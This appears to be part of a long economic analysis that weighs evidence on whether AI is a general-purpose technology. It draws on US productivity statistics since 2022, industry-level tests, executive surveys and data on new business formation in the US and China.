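| Source | What it could show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| National accounts, by industry | Software investment by hospitals, builders and manufacturers | Leaves out AI subscriptions |
| Census Bureau's AI questions | Share of firms that trained staff, changed workflows or invested in technology | Counts firms, not dollars or hours |
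| Statistics Canada's business survey | Changes in training and staffing because of AI | Counts firms, and covers only Canada |
| European Investment Bank's survey | Share of investment that goes to research, training, software and similar assets | Does not separate AI from other purposes |
| Census Bureau's survey of plant managers | Management practices, with linked data on inventories and robots | Appears only every few years |

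Software investment outside the technology sector may be the most useful of these, because the government already publishes it by industry. A sustained rise among builders or hospitals would suggest that they were creating their own applications. The economy-wide total is much less informative, since technology companies account for so much of it.

AI also distorts the software figures. As with research, statisticians value software that a firm writes for itself mainly by what it costs. If AI halves the programmers' hours, recorded investment can fall by half even though the firm gets the same program. To correct for this, analysts would need to count new applications or adjust for the falling cost of writing them. The national accounts also exclude subscriptions from investment, treating them as running costs, like electricity bills.

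The surveys measure training and reorganization more directly. The U.S. Census Bureau asks firms whether they have trained staff, changed workflows or invested in new technology to use AI. Only about 10% of the firms it contacts respond, but it still received about 117,000 responses last winter. In spring 2026, Statistics Canada (2026) added questions about changes in training and staffing caused by AI. Firms in the European Union devote 35% of their investment to assets such as research, training and software, according to EU Neighbours' *EIB investment survey 2025* (2025). Firms buy these assets for many reasons besides AI, so a change in that share would be hard to interpret without asking them why they made the purchases.

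Existing estimates of organizational spending are of limited use because economists commonly assume that managers spend a fixed fifth of their time improving how the firm works, a convention that Corrado, Hulten and Sichel introduced. The estimates therefore rise when firms hire more managers or pay them more, but they would not change if the same managers began spending half their time redesigning the business around AI, as the general-purpose view predicts.

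Asking firms how many hours their staff spend on training and redesign would avoid this problem. The most informative answers would come from firms that have used AI for at least three years, because new adopters have to spend something under either hypothesis. A rise in total spending could therefore mean only that more firms had started using AI.

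## What US productivity figures show since 2022

Philip Luck of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) calculates that US labor productivity, or output per hour worked, has grown 2.4% a year since 2022, up from about 1.3% a year from 2013 to 2019. Ten years at the faster rate would leave output per hour about 11% higher than ten years at the slower one.

The newest figures are stronger still. On December 8, 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics raised its estimate of third-quarter productivity growth from an annual rate of 3.6% to 4.9%, the fastest since the third quarter of 2020 (*Productivity and Costs*, 2026). Output grew at a 4.9% rate and hours did not grow. Growth over the full year, which is steadier than the quarterly rate, was revised from 2.1% to 2.4%. Employers added only 63,000 jobs a month in the third quarter, while GDP grew at a 4.3% rate. Mutikani (2026),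 in *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher*, suggests that the surge in productivity could explain the slow hiring.

These rates look high mainly because the 2010s were weak. Output per hour has grown 2.3% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% a year in the previous business cycle and 2.2% on average since 1947. Growth has been weaker in manufacturing, where output per hour fell 0.1% over the past year and has risen only 0.3% a year since 2019.

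In a November talk at Stanford, San Francisco Fed president Mary Daly compared AI with earlier technologies using a ten-year moving average of labor productivity growth (Daly 2026, *Keynote Remarks by Mary C. Daly at SIEPR’s Policy Forum*). Electrification produced a large, long boom and the internet a smaller one, and she said AI's effect did not yet look as big as electrification's. But a ten-year average reacts slowly. Six and a half years of growth at 1.5% followed by three and a half at 2.5% average 1.85%, so her chart would barely show a boom that began in 2023.

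### After allowing for equipment and effort

Most of the pickup in US productivity growth since 2022 came from extra equipment and more intensive use of it. The San Francisco Fed estimates that output per hour in the business sector grew 2.5% a year from early 2023 to mid-2026, up from 1.5% a year from 2005 to 2022. Capital investment and utilization contributed 1.3 percentage points of the 2.5, nearly double their earlier contribution. Total factor productivity (TFP) growth rose only from 0.5% a year to 0.7%, which accounts for about 0.2 points of the one-point pickup. TFP grew about 2% a year during the computer boom.

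The recent quarterly figures for utilization-adjusted TFP are weaker. Luck cites growth of 0.07% over the four quarters to early 2026. The San Francisco Fed's next update brought the four-quarter figure down to −0.42%, with these annual rates for each quarter:

| Quarter | Output per hour | Utilization | Utilization-adjusted TFP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | 4.55% | 1.16% | 2.35% |
| Q4 2025 | 2.33% | 0.72% | 0.30% |
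| Q1 2026 | 0.08% | 2.32% | −2.13% |
| Q2 2026 | 1.20% | 1.85% | −2.19% |

The strong third quarter of 2026 will probably not bring the yearly figure far above zero. When it replaces the third quarter of 2025 in the calculation, the growth rates of the other three quarters add up to −4.0%, so adjusted TFP would have to grow at a rate above 4.0% that quarter for the yearly figure to be positive. Adjusted TFP grew at 2.35% in the third quarter of 2025, when output per hour grew almost as fast as it did a year later.

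The adjustment is imprecise because economists cannot observe how hard people work and have to estimate it, largely from changes in hours per worker. Technology does not get worse by 2% a year, so the quarters of negative growth must partly reflect errors or, if the J-curve theory is right, uncounted investment. Data covering several years are more reliable, and they show TFP growing slightly faster than before.

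The San Francisco Fed's statistical model of high and low productivity growth produces similarly mixed results. Using data through the end of 2025, it estimates the probability that the economy was in a high-growth period at 57% based on labor productivity and 21% based on utilization-adjusted TFP.

### Why firms need so few extra hours

In the year to the third quarter of 2026, output grew 2.6% and hours worked grew only 0.2%. Economists agree that hours have grown unusually slowly since 2022 but disagree about why.

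Erik Brynjolfsson, one of the economists who proposed the J-curve, argues that AI has begun to raise productivity (Ma 2026, *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*). In February 2026 the government cut its estimate of job gains in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, compared with 1.46 million in 2024. Because the economy had kept growing, he inferred that each worker had produced more. He estimated that productivity grew about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double its average over the previous decade, and concluded that firms were moving from an investment phase to a "harvest phase". He added that it would take several more periods of strong growth to confirm a lasting change.

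Brynjolfsson was right that the lower job figures would raise measured productivity. In March the Bureau of Labor Statistics lowered its estimates of hours for every quarter from the spring of 2024 to the summer of 2025 and left output unchanged. But his estimate of 2.7% productivity growth was too high, as the bureau later reported 2.2% for private businesses outside farming. Forecasters had expected GDP to grow at a 3.7% rate in the fourth quarter of 2025, and the San Francisco Fed later estimated that business output grew at 2.2% that quarter.

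His conclusion also fits the J-curve poorly. In that theory, measured TFP growth picks up when investment in the technology slows. AI investment is still accelerating, most firms have hardly begun to reorganize, and adjusted TFP is flat. Firms that invested in machine learning before 2022 might be seeing returns now, but nobody has yet shown that they account for the national pickup.

Luck argues that firms kept more workers than they needed in 2020 and 2021 because they expected demand to recover quickly. When it recovered slowly, they let staff numbers stagnate or fall and met new orders with the people they had. Through 2025, labor input grew about 1.3 percentage points a year more slowly than in 2013–2019, while output growth barely changed. He compares this with the years after the 2009 recession, when output per hour rose because hours fell faster than output. In the computer boom,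 by contrast, output growth rose from about 3% to about 5% a year. Hours were rising even in 1987–1995, before that boom.

One weakness of the comparison with 2009 is that unemployment reached 10% that year but has stayed near 4.1% since late 2024. The San Francisco Fed infers that growth in labor supply and labor demand has slowed together. If firms can't find many more workers, even an excellent technology would raise output per hour without producing the 5% output growth of the late 1990s. Steady output from fewer hours is therefore compatible with both labor hoarding and labor-saving technology.

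Productivity has grown about 1.1 percentage points a year faster than before for almost four years, which adds up to about 4%. For labor hoarding to explain all of that, about one paid hour in 25 must have produced nothing at the end of 2022, the equivalent of more than six million full-time workers. That effect would end once the surplus labor was gone, so each further year of growth above 2% makes hoarding a less likely explanation for the whole pickup.

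Carollo and colleagues at the Federal Reserve Board conclude that the productivity pickup mostly predates generative AI and that AI's effects on employment so far are small and mixed. They think the surge in data-center investment could speed up growth over the next several years, and that large, lasting effects from AI are likely.

The timing of the pickup in US productivity growth supports doubts that AI caused it. Growth was already faster in 2023, and in September of that year only 3.7% of firms used AI to produce goods or services. That share had nearly tripled by late 2025 and has risen further since, yet annual productivity growth has stayed between about 2% and 2.5%. If AI caused the pickup, growth should have increased as AI spread, unless some other source of growth faded at the same time. The release of hoarded labor could be such a source, so a small but growing contribution from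 AI remains possible.

### Capital growth and the missing workers

Luck and the San Francisco Fed appear to contradict each other about capital. He finds that growth in capital input has fallen since 2013–2019 and considers this hard to reconcile with heavy investment in labor-saving technology. The bank finds that capital contributes more to productivity growth than before. Both can be right because labor productivity depends on capital per hour. In 2025 capital input grew 2.7% and hours grew 0.4%. Suppose capital had previously grown 3.0% a year and hours 1.7%. With a capital share of 0.38, the contributions are:

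before: 0.38 × (3.0 − 1.7) = 0.5 points

in 2025: 0.38 × (2.7 − 0.4) = 0.9 points

Capital deepening adds 0.4 percentage points more to growth than it did in the 2010s, even though firms are adding equipment more slowly. Part of the increase may therefore reflect slow hiring, so the increase is weaker evidence of an AI investment boom than it looks.

Lower immigration can also raise productivity without any new technology. *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, an Economist article in The Nightly, notes that tighter immigration policy has removed many workers from farming and construction, where output per worker is relatively low. Suppose 90 workers each produce $100 an hour and 10 each produce $50, for an average of $95. If two of the less productive workers leave, the average rises by about 1%, although no worker produces more. A sharp decline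 in temporary employment has had a similar effect.

The count of workers might also be wrong. The Productivity Institute's *U.S. Productivity Growth Revival Appears* explains that many firms include unauthorized immigrants when they report their headcount to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, but leave them out of reports to state unemployment insurance programs, which require names and Social Security numbers. The bureau uses the state reports to correct its job figures each year, and this correction produced the cut in 2025 job gains that impressed Brynjolfsson. The number of workers affected is unknown, but if firms recently dropped 500,000 people from the state reports while still employing them, measured hours would be about 0.3% too low, making measured productivity about 0.3% too high.

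### Luck's test across industries

National totals aren't enough to distinguish these explanations, so Luck compared industries. If AI saved labor, hours growth should have slowed most in industries with high AI exposure, meaning those where AI could do or speed up a large share of tasks. He tried six measures of exposure, including one built from about two million conversations with Anthropic's Claude models. None predicted which industries' hours growth slowed after 2022 or which industries had faster productivity growth through 2024.

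He then replaced the AI measures with an estimate of how far each industry had held on to workers through 2021. Hours growth slowed more after 2022 in industries that had held on to more workers, and the relationship was statistically significant. It remained strong when he included each AI measure in the same calculation.

This is good evidence that something other than AI slowed hiring, but it is weaker evidence of hoarding, for two reasons. First, an industry such as warehousing may have hired heavily in 2021 because demand was high, then stopped when customers returned to shops. It would appear to have hoarded workers even if all of them had been busy. Second, if statisticians overstated an industry's hours in 2021, it would appear to have had too many workers that year and slower growth in hours afterwards.

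The result also concerns hours more than productivity. An industry can hire less because its sales are weak, without becoming more efficient. The failure of the AI measures is also weak evidence about the period since 2024, because few firms used AI heavily before then. Luck claims only that AI had not changed whole industries by 2024, which is compatible with both the general-purpose view and the narrow view.

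The Congressional Budget Office assumed in February 2026 that AI will raise productivity. Luck estimates that federal borrowing would be about $2.2 trillion higher over ten years if the part of the productivity pickup that comes from slower hiring fully reversed.

### Newer and conflicting tests

The official accounts that divide each industry's growth into contributions from capital, labor and TFP end in 2024, even after the US Bureau of Economic Analysis updated them in April (BEA 2026), so researchers have to use simpler measures for later years. Three of the tests below use these accounts or similar data through 2024: Luck's, *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA’s Industry Economic Accounts* by the bureau's economists Highfill and Samuels (2026), and an analysis of 59 industries published by the National Academies. The San Francisco Fed's analysis and *A New U.S. Productivity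 Chapter?* by the Kansas City Fed economists Çakır Melek and Miller (2026) include data from 2025.

| Test | Measure of AI | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS | Six measures of exposure | To 2024 | No link with faster productivity growth |
| Highfill and Samuels | Share of firms using AI in 2022 | 2022–23 | TFP growth about 2 points a year higher in heavy-use industries |
| National Academies | Share of tasks AI could speed up | 2021–24 | Strong link with labor productivity, no significant link with TFP |
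| Çakır Melek and Miller | AI adoption | To mid-2025 | Faster growth in industries with more AI, but little of the national pickup explained |
| San Francisco Fed | AI adoption in Census surveys | 2024–25, against 2006–19 | Fast adopters contributed no more than before |

The tests disagree partly because some measure growth and others measure a change in growth. Highfill and Samuels report that through 2021, output per hour grew 2.9% a year in AI-intensive industries and 1.2% in the others. Productivity was growing faster in industries such as software and professional services long before generative AI. A simple comparison of growth across industries for 2021–24 will therefore find a link with AI exposure even if AI had no effect. Luck and the San Francisco Fed avoid this problem by comparing each industry with its own past.

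Highfill and Samuels also compare industries with their past, and they still find a large effect. It is probably too large for AI to have caused. The average TFP growth rates in their data are:

AI-intensive industries: from 0.75% a year to 2.01%, a rise of 1.26 points

other industries: from 0.47% a year to −0.41%, a fall of 0.88 points

1.26 + 0.88 = 2.14 points

About two-fifths of the estimated effect comes from other industries getting worse, which AI is unlikely to have caused. The rest is also hard to attribute to AI, because only about 5% of firms used it in 2022. Even if AI users produced half of an industry's output, their TFP would have had to grow about four points a year faster to raise the whole industry's growth rate by two points. When the researchers defined AI-intensive industries by their use of AI in 2018, the estimate fell to 0.9 points, with a margin of error of about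 two points either way. They describe their results as preliminary.

If AI is causing the productivity gains, exposed industries should do better in countries where firms use it more. Scott Davis of the Dallas Fed checks this in *International comparisons show AI effect on productivity*. He finds that productivity tended to grow faster in US industries with more AI exposure, and says this fits a pattern across countries that appears related to high AI use. This is better evidence for AI's effect than a comparison within the United States alone. But countries that use AI heavily may also have stronger software industries or more flexible labor markets, which could help the same industries.

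The San Francisco Fed's result is the most useful of those that include 2025, because it covers the period of fastest adoption and compares industries with their own past. AI use is highest in professional services, information, finance and education. Of these, only professional services contributed more to national productivity growth than it did before the pandemic. The Kansas City Fed economists similarly found that a small set of industries accounted for most of the pickup. This is much narrower than the acceleration that electricity brought to manufacturing in the 1920s.

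### The information sector

The clearest signs of AI in the productivity data come from the industry that makes AI, the information sector, which includes publishing, telecommunications and data centers. According to the St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026), output per worker in the sector grew 13.7% over the year to mid-2026, compared with 2.2% in the whole economy. The sector usually grows quickly, but 13.7% is well above its average of 7.7% since 2010.

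Information employs only 1.8% of workers but produces about 5.5% of GDP. Its extra growth of six points would therefore add about this much to national growth:

0.055 × 6.0 = 0.33 percentage points

That is about a third of the increase in national output-per-worker growth over its average since 2010, so one small sector could explain a noticeable part of the pickup.

Some of this growth could come from technology companies laying off excess staff they hired during the pandemic. Stephen Brown of Capital Economics, whom Ma quotes, accepts that explanation for the early job cuts but credits AI with the later ones because they continued while the industry's output boomed. AI may well be helping programmers, but data centers would raise output per worker anyway, since they need few employees and their sales grow as other firms buy more AI.

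A rise in the productivity of AI producers fits both hypotheses, because the makers of a popular narrow tool would also sell much more without hiring many people. A general-purpose technology should eventually raise its customers' productivity too, so productivity in hospitals, construction and manufacturing is a better test.

### What executives report

Surveys of executives can estimate AI's effect without inferring it from industry totals. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 748 senior financial executives between November 2025 and January 2026. On average, they believed AI had raised their firms' labor productivity by 1.8% in 2025.

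The researchers also asked how much AI had changed each firm's revenue and employment, and used the answers to calculate the implied gain in revenue per worker. If AI raised revenue by 0.5% and cut staff by 0.1%, for example, the implied gain would be about 0.6%. The implied gains were about 0.8% in high-skill services such as finance and about 0.4% in manufacturing, construction and low-skill services, much smaller than the gains executives perceived.

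The smaller figures are more believable. Output per hour in US business grew 2.2% in 2025, so if AI had added 1.8 points nationwide, everything else would have added only 0.4 points. Baslandze and colleagues suggest the gap arises because better products and faster work take time to bring in revenue. Executives may also notice the hours AI saves and overlook the hours staff spend checking its work.

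Even the smaller figures, 0.4% to 0.8% in one year, would be large for the whole economy, since Acemoglu expects a gain of about that size over ten years. But revenue per worker can rise without any increase in national output. If AI helps a firm write better advertisements and win customers from a rival, its revenue rises and the rival's falls. The gains were largest at firms that invested in AI to develop new products, which can add to national output, or to reach customers more effectively, which mostly doesn't when those customers come from competitors.

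Executives expected the implied gains to roughly double in 2026. Their past forecasts of sales growth have been accurate, but the effect of a new technology is harder to forecast than sales. Repeating the survey could show whether the gains met these expectations.

### From a faster task to a more productive country

Experiments regularly find that AI makes people much faster at particular tasks. Goldman Sachs found gains of about 30% in two specific uses, but "no meaningful relationship" between AI and productivity across the economy (Lichtenberg 2026, *Goldman finds 'no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity'*). These findings are compatible because several factors affect whether faster tasks raise national productivity.

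Saving a worker time may not raise output. Suppose an analyst finishes a weekly report in four hours instead of six. If she spends the two hours she saves on work the firm can sell, its output rises. If the firm cuts her paid hours, its output per hour rises. But if she takes more care over other work or works at an easier pace, the firm pays for the same hours and sells the same amount, so the productivity figures don't change even though she is better off.

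Faster work may also pile up at the next step, for example when a lawyer has to read every contract that AI drafts. And experiments tend to test easy tasks, which is why Acemoglu lowered his estimate. In Senate testimony, Rinehart (2026) warned that quality can stagnate or fall when people use AI for tasks beyond its abilities, or when it encourages them to multitask or rely on it too much.

The largest reason for the difference is that AI has so far affected a small share of all working hours. A rough calculation for late 2025 starts with the 41% of workers who used generative AI at work. Suppose they used it for 1.5 hours of a forty-hour week, the average among executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey, and produced 30% more in those hours:

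0.41 × (1.5 ÷ 40) × 0.30 = 0.0046

Output per hour would be about 0.5% higher, or about 0.15 points a year over the three years after ChatGPT's release, which is too little to show up in the yearly figures. According to Fortune, the St. Louis Fed reported 1.9% in extra productivity growth since late 2022, and the 0.5% gain would be only about a quarter of that. Workers may use AI for more hours than executives do, but they would have to use it about four times as much as executives for AI to account for all the extra growth.

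The economist Alex Imas first wrote in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that the gains found in experiments had not reached the national statistics. In March 2026, after a large upward revision to the data, he wrote that he now saw signs of them. The calculation above suggests how much more AI use it would take to make the gains clear in the statistics. If half of all workers used AI for a fifth of their hours and produced 30% more in those hours, output per hour would be 3% higher. Spread over three years, that would add a percentage point a year to productivity growth, about as much as the whole pickup since 2022.

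## New firms

Someone building a first factory in 1900 could plan it around electric motors instead of shafts and belts. New firms have no money invested in old equipment and no routines to undo. Younger American plants also lost less than older ones when they adopted AI. If AI is a general-purpose technology, new firms should therefore multiply in the industries that use it, such as medicine, insurance and construction, and take business from established competitors. If AI is a narrow tool, most of the extra firms should be suppliers of AI products, because a new clinic has little advantage over an old one if both can buy the same billing software.

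New firms could also provide an early signal, because people start them in the hope of later profits. Bena, Bian and Giannetti (2026) argue in *Prompted to Start* that the effects of a general-purpose technology should appear among new firms sooner than in national statistics or in established firms. But founders can be wrong, as many were during the internet boom of the late 1990s.

### Electricity and the computer

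Jovanovic and Rousseau measured the entry of new firms by the value of companies newly listed on US stock exchanges, as a share of the market's total value. The share surged between 1895 and 1929 and again after 1977, close to the dates they give for the spread of electricity and information technology. The average age of the largest companies also stayed level or fell in both periods, which means younger companies were replacing older ones at the top.

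Stock listings are an imperfect measure of entry, because a company may list decades after its founding, and more companies list when share prices are high, as they were during stock market booms in both periods. Comparing industries gives a better test. If the technology drew in new firms, the industries with the most new listings should have ended up using it most. Jovanovic and Rousseau found a positive relationship in both eras, but it explained only 3% of the differences among 15 manufacturing industries for electricity, and 1% of the differences among a wider set of industries for computers. Neither result was statistically significant. Entry rose while the two technologies spread, but their work provides little evidence that it rose most in the industries that used them most.

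The best-known newcomers included suppliers of the new technology, such as General Electric and Intel, and users such as Amazon, which sold books with it and went public three years after its founding. Some old companies also did well. Procter & Gamble, founded in 1837, became one of the largest American companies in 1932 after it began sponsoring radio serials. A general-purpose technology can therefore transform an industry without filling it with new firms.

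*AI as "Co-founder"* (Cai, Gu and colleagues, 2025) cites research by Ryan Decker and others that found falling startup rates in the United States in the decades when computers were spreading. An analyst who expected a general-purpose technology to raise the total number of startups would therefore have wrongly concluded that the computer was not one.

### Startups in exposed industries

Bena and colleagues estimate that after generative AI arrived, the number of new firms rose about 20% more in industries with high AI exposure than in others. They measured exposure by how often people used Anthropic's Claude for the tasks that make up each industry's jobs, and treated industries above the median as highly exposed. They counted new single-location firms from 2020 to 2024 in Data Axle, a commercial business directory.

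The effect was much smaller in official data. When Bena and colleagues used business applications, which are requests for an employer tax number, the increase was 3.8% larger in exposed sectors, and 5.5% larger for applications by corporations. Part of the gap may come from the official data's roughly 20 broad sectors, which mix exposed industries with unexposed ones. Small industries may also inflate the 20%, because an industry that goes from five new firms a year to six has the same percentage increase as one that goes from 5,000 to 6,000 but adds almost nothing to the national total. The 3.8% is therefore the safer guide to how much entry AI has added nationally.

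The pandemic doesn't seem to explain the difference between industries. When Bena and colleagues grouped industries by how many firms had closed in 2020 and 2021 and let each group follow its own trend, their estimates did not change. Leaving out 2020 made the estimates slightly larger.

It is less clear whether the new firms use AI or supply it. Software and other information technology industries were the most exposed, so much of the extra entry could come from the technology sector. Bena and colleagues also used AI tools to classify startups from their websites and other online evidence. Among those founded in 2023 or later that they could classify, 43% sold products that depend on generative AI. Of the companies selling such products, 1.3% were building core models or infrastructure, while 57% were building products for a particular industry or type of work.

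A startup that sells AI billing software to clinics fits both views. Its product is a new invention built on AI, which favors the general-purpose view. But the startup is also a supplier whose sales will stop growing once most clinics have bought the software, which fits the narrow view. How clinics use the software would be more informative. The general-purpose view gains support if the software lets someone open a new kind of clinic that established ones struggle to copy, while the narrow view gains support if clinics use it to send the same bills with fewer clerks.

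### Smaller staffs and faster growth

Gupta, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI and Entrepreneurship*, followed 94,789 American startups founded between 2018 and 2021, before ChatGPT. They estimated each startup's AI exposure from its mix of jobs in late 2022, then compared startups in the same industry and state. Their estimates describe a startup in which AI could affect every task:

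| Outcome after ChatGPT's release | Change at full exposure |
|---|---|
| Employment | About 8% lower |
| Contributions to software projects on the website GitHub | 64% higher |
| Chance of being in the top fifth for sales per employee | 20% higher |
| Chance of receiving venture capital | 21% higher |

The average startup had an exposure of 31%, so typical effects would be roughly a third as large. Employment fell within two quarters, mostly through departures rather than slower hiring, and mostly among junior staff. It fell much more, by about 19%, at startups whose founders had computer science degrees, which suggests that the ability to use AI mattered.

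The rise in sales per employee is consistent with AI making these firms more productive, but it is weaker evidence than the employment figures. Gupta and colleagues could match only 45% of the startups to sales records and 20% to GitHub. A startup that replaces a designer with purchased AI services also raises its sales per employee, even if it spends as much as before. To show a gain in productivity, researchers would have to subtract what each startup pays its suppliers from its sales.

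New startups were smaller too. Bena and colleagues found that those in more exposed fields began with about 25% fewer employees, from an average of 4.6. They argue that the larger number of firms more than made up for this, because employment at firms less than two years old rose 7.4% in exposed industries. Their own estimates don't combine so neatly:

1.20 × 0.75 = 0.90

With 20% more firms, each 25% smaller, employment should have fallen by 10%. The mismatch probably arises because the size estimate comes from Crunchbase, a database dominated by technology startups, while the employment figure comes from official records covering all young firms. The official figure is more reliable, but it was not calculated by combining the other estimates.

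Gupta and colleagues found 6% more new startups after ChatGPT in markets with high exposure to AI, but total startup employment hardly changed because existing startups had cut jobs. Venture capital firms that had invested in these markets made about 7% more first investments, which were about 12% smaller. These results suggest that AI has made it cheaper to try out a business idea, but it will take longer to learn whether the ideas are good.

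### Company registrations in China

Cai and colleagues found a larger effect in China, where they studied more than 12 million firms registered from 2021 to 2024. They divided the country into cells of about five square kilometers and compared cells in the same city. A cell counted as strong in AI if someone there had filed an AI patent between 2010 and 2019. After ChatGPT's release, these cells gained about five more new firms per quarter than the others. Across the country, that comes to about 51,000 additional firms a quarter, or 6.0% of all new firms.

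Small firms accounted for the whole increase in entry, while entry by larger firms fell. Entry grew most in industries that could apply AI, such as retail, business services and online platforms, and fell slightly in construction and manufacturing. The share of founders who had recently started another company fell, which suggests that AI helped people without business experience. Most of the effect disappeared when Cai and colleagues repeated the analysis with patents unrelated to AI, so local inventiveness in general is unlikely to explain the increase.

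The 6.0% estimate depends on AI having had no effect on firms in the other cells. If AI led founders to open in a technology district instead of a few kilometers away, the method would count the change in location as an additional firm. The estimate could also reflect the end of China's strict pandemic controls in December 2022, a week after ChatGPT's release, if business districts with many AI inventors recovered faster than their neighbors. An immediate jump in new firms would be hard to attribute to AI because OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in China, and Chinese companies opened similar chatbots to the general public only in the second half of 2023.

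A change in the law may have exaggerated the shift to small firms. Cai and colleagues call a firm small if its registered capital, the amount its owners promise to put in, is under one million yuan. In December 2023 China adopted a company law, in force from July 2024, that required owners of most companies to pay in what they had promised within five years. Founders who used to promise large sums to look impressive now had a reason to promise less, so the same business might have registered as large in 2022 and small in 2024.

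### Half a million applications and 28,000 employers

Americans filed 501,609 business applications in October 2026, after seasonal adjustment, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Formation Statistics Press Release*. The bureau projects that 27,867 of them, about one in 18, will lead to a business with a payroll within four quarters.

The gap is large because a tax number is useful to people who never plan to hire. A firm needs one to pay employees, but a partnership needs one even if it has no staff, and many self-employed people request one to open a business bank account. The bureau estimates how many applicants will hire based on how many earlier applicants with similar characteristics did. The projection leaves out firms that first hire more than four quarters after applying, and it does not measure how many firms opened in October.

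| | Applications per month | New employers within four quarters, per month | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | About 290,000 | 26,100 (projected) | 9% |
| 2023 | 456,600 | 24,300 (counted) | 5.3% |
| October 2025 | 498,400 | 29,600 (projected) | 5.9% |
| October 2026 | 501,600 | 27,900 (projected) | 5.6% |

Business applications rose by more than half between 2019 and 2023, while the number that led to firms with employees fell slightly. That slight fall means little, because the 2019 figure is a projection from an older series that the U.S. Census Bureau has since replaced, *Projected Business Formations Within 4 Quarters for the United States*. Most of the rise in applications came before ChatGPT. The Census Bureau's *Business Applications* series shows an increase from about 3.5 million in 2019 to 5.41 million in 2021, when people were leaving jobs and selling online during the pandemic.

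Applications since then have not followed AI adoption closely. They fell to 5.08 million in 2022, rose to 5.48 million in 2023, fell to 5.21 million in 2024 and reached 5.62 million in 2025, only 4% above the 2021 figure. Monthly applications rose again in 2026, to 578,926 in July, but by October they were less than 1% above their level a year earlier. The number of projected employers that month was about 6% below the 29,562 projected for October 2025.

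The apparent rise in new employers since 2023 may not be real. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Formations Within Four Quarters*, which counts firms that began paying staff, stops at the end of 2023, and every later figure is a projection. If applicants now hire less often than similar applicants did in the past, the projections are too high. If applicants became employers at the 2023 rate, October's applications would produce about 26,700 employers, roughly as many as in 2019.

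### Which sectors are growing

Gallacher (2026), in *Firm Entry and AI Exposure*, compared changes in applications across 19 broad sectors between October 2022 and March 2026. He used an exposure index that runs from −2.0 for farming to 2.0 for finance. Applications grew about 15 percentage points more for each extra point of exposure. The pattern has several exceptions:

| Sector | AI exposure | Change in applications |
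|---|---|---|
| Finance and insurance | 2.04 | +7% |
| Professional services | 1.71 | +46% |
| Education | 1.34 | +29% |
| Information | 1.11 | +38% |
| Health care | 0.59 | +32% |
| Manufacturing | −0.41 | −7% |
| Construction | −1.10 | +7% |
| Farming, forestry and fishing | −2.00 | −17% |

Growth in health care and education is stronger evidence for the general-purpose view than growth in information, because those two sectors mostly use AI rather than sell it. But finance, which has the highest exposure to AI, grew no faster than construction. Professional services accounted for about two-fifths of the growth across the 19 sectors. That sector includes software consultants as well as lawyers, accountants and designers, so the broad total doesn't distinguish firms that supply AI from firms that use it.

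The timing of the growth is some evidence of an AI effect. Applications in exposed sectors pulled ahead briefly in early 2023, fell back, and have been significantly ahead in every month since May 2024, by a widening margin. Companies were releasing more capable models and the first AI agents in that period. But when Gallacher treated everything after October 2022 as a single period, the estimated effect was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

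Remote work is the most serious rival explanation. The sectors most exposed to AI are also the ones where people can work from home, with a correlation of 0.91 between the two measures. Across 82 narrower industries, the effect of AI exposure disappeared once Gallacher accounted for remote work, while the effect of remote work remained strong. He replies that remote work is almost a by-product of AI exposure, since both depend on working at a computer, so including it removes part of what he wants to measure. That is a fair objection, but the same overlap means he can't establish from his data which of the two caused the growth.

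Remote work has been common since 2020, so it doesn't easily explain why the gap started widening in 2024. The weak job market fits the timing better. Hiring slowed in 2025 and 2026, and an accountant or designer who can't find a job may apply for a tax number and work freelance. Bena and colleagues found no sign that layoffs had pushed founders into starting firms, but their sample includes no startups founded after 2024.

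Few of the new applicants seem to expect to hire. For a sector with an exposure of zero, Gallacher's estimates imply that all applications rose 13% while applications that gave a date for paying wages fell 28%. The same estimates for professional services give:

all applications: 13.2 + (15.0 × 1.71) = 39% higher

applications with planned wages: −27.6 + (10.9 × 1.71) = 9% lower

Exposed sectors did better than others on both measures, but the estimates still imply fewer new firms planning to hire in this large and highly exposed sector. The U.S. Census Bureau reported 36,647 *Business Applications with Planned Wages* for March 2026, about 7% of all business applications.

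### When starting a firm gets cheaper

AI could increase the number of firms just by making them cheaper to start. Suppose a founder once paid $5,000 for a contract, a website and help with the accounts, and AI cuts the cost to $2,000. A business idea that would earn $3,000 is now worth trying, because it leaves the founder $1,000 after costs. Ideas that would earn $50,000 were already worth trying, so the extra firms tend to be the least valuable ones.

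The increase would also end once founders had tried the ideas that the lower cost made worthwhile. The number of new firms each year would then settle at a higher level. A narrow tool would follow this pattern even if it led to thousands of new firms in dozens of industries. A rise in applications to start businesses across the economy is therefore weaker evidence for distinguishing the hypotheses than it may seem, and a rise among firms with no staff is weaker still.

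Lower paperwork costs can still matter later, because a few firms that start as cheap experiments may grow into large companies that nobody would have funded before. Researchers cannot identify these companies by counting applications, so they have to follow new firms after they open.

### Survival, hiring and productivity

About half of new American firms with employees close within five years. If AI gives newcomers a lasting advantage, firms founded since 2023 in industries that use AI should survive longer than firms founded in the same industries before the pandemic. If AI has mainly encouraged people to try weaker ideas, the newer firms should fail more often. Researchers should include only firms with staff or substantial sales, because a one-person company can exist on paper for years without doing any business.

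Hiring is harder to interpret, since an excellent AI-based firm might need few people. The startups that Gupta and colleagues studied grew faster with smaller staffs. Low hiring at the start therefore fits both hypotheses, but over several years a successful firm should win enough customers to need more workers, or at least take a growing share of its industry's sales. If thousands of new firms stayed tiny, that would suggest AI had made self-employment easier without changing how their industries work.

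Productivity would be the most direct evidence. Suppose that after five years, new firms do 10% of the work in an industry and produce 20% more per hour than established firms:

0.10 × 20% = 2%

Output per hour in the industry would be 2% higher than if the newcomers had only matched their rivals, or about 0.4 percentage points a year. The gain would be larger if established firms copied the newcomers. Here too, researchers would have to subtract what each firm pays its suppliers.

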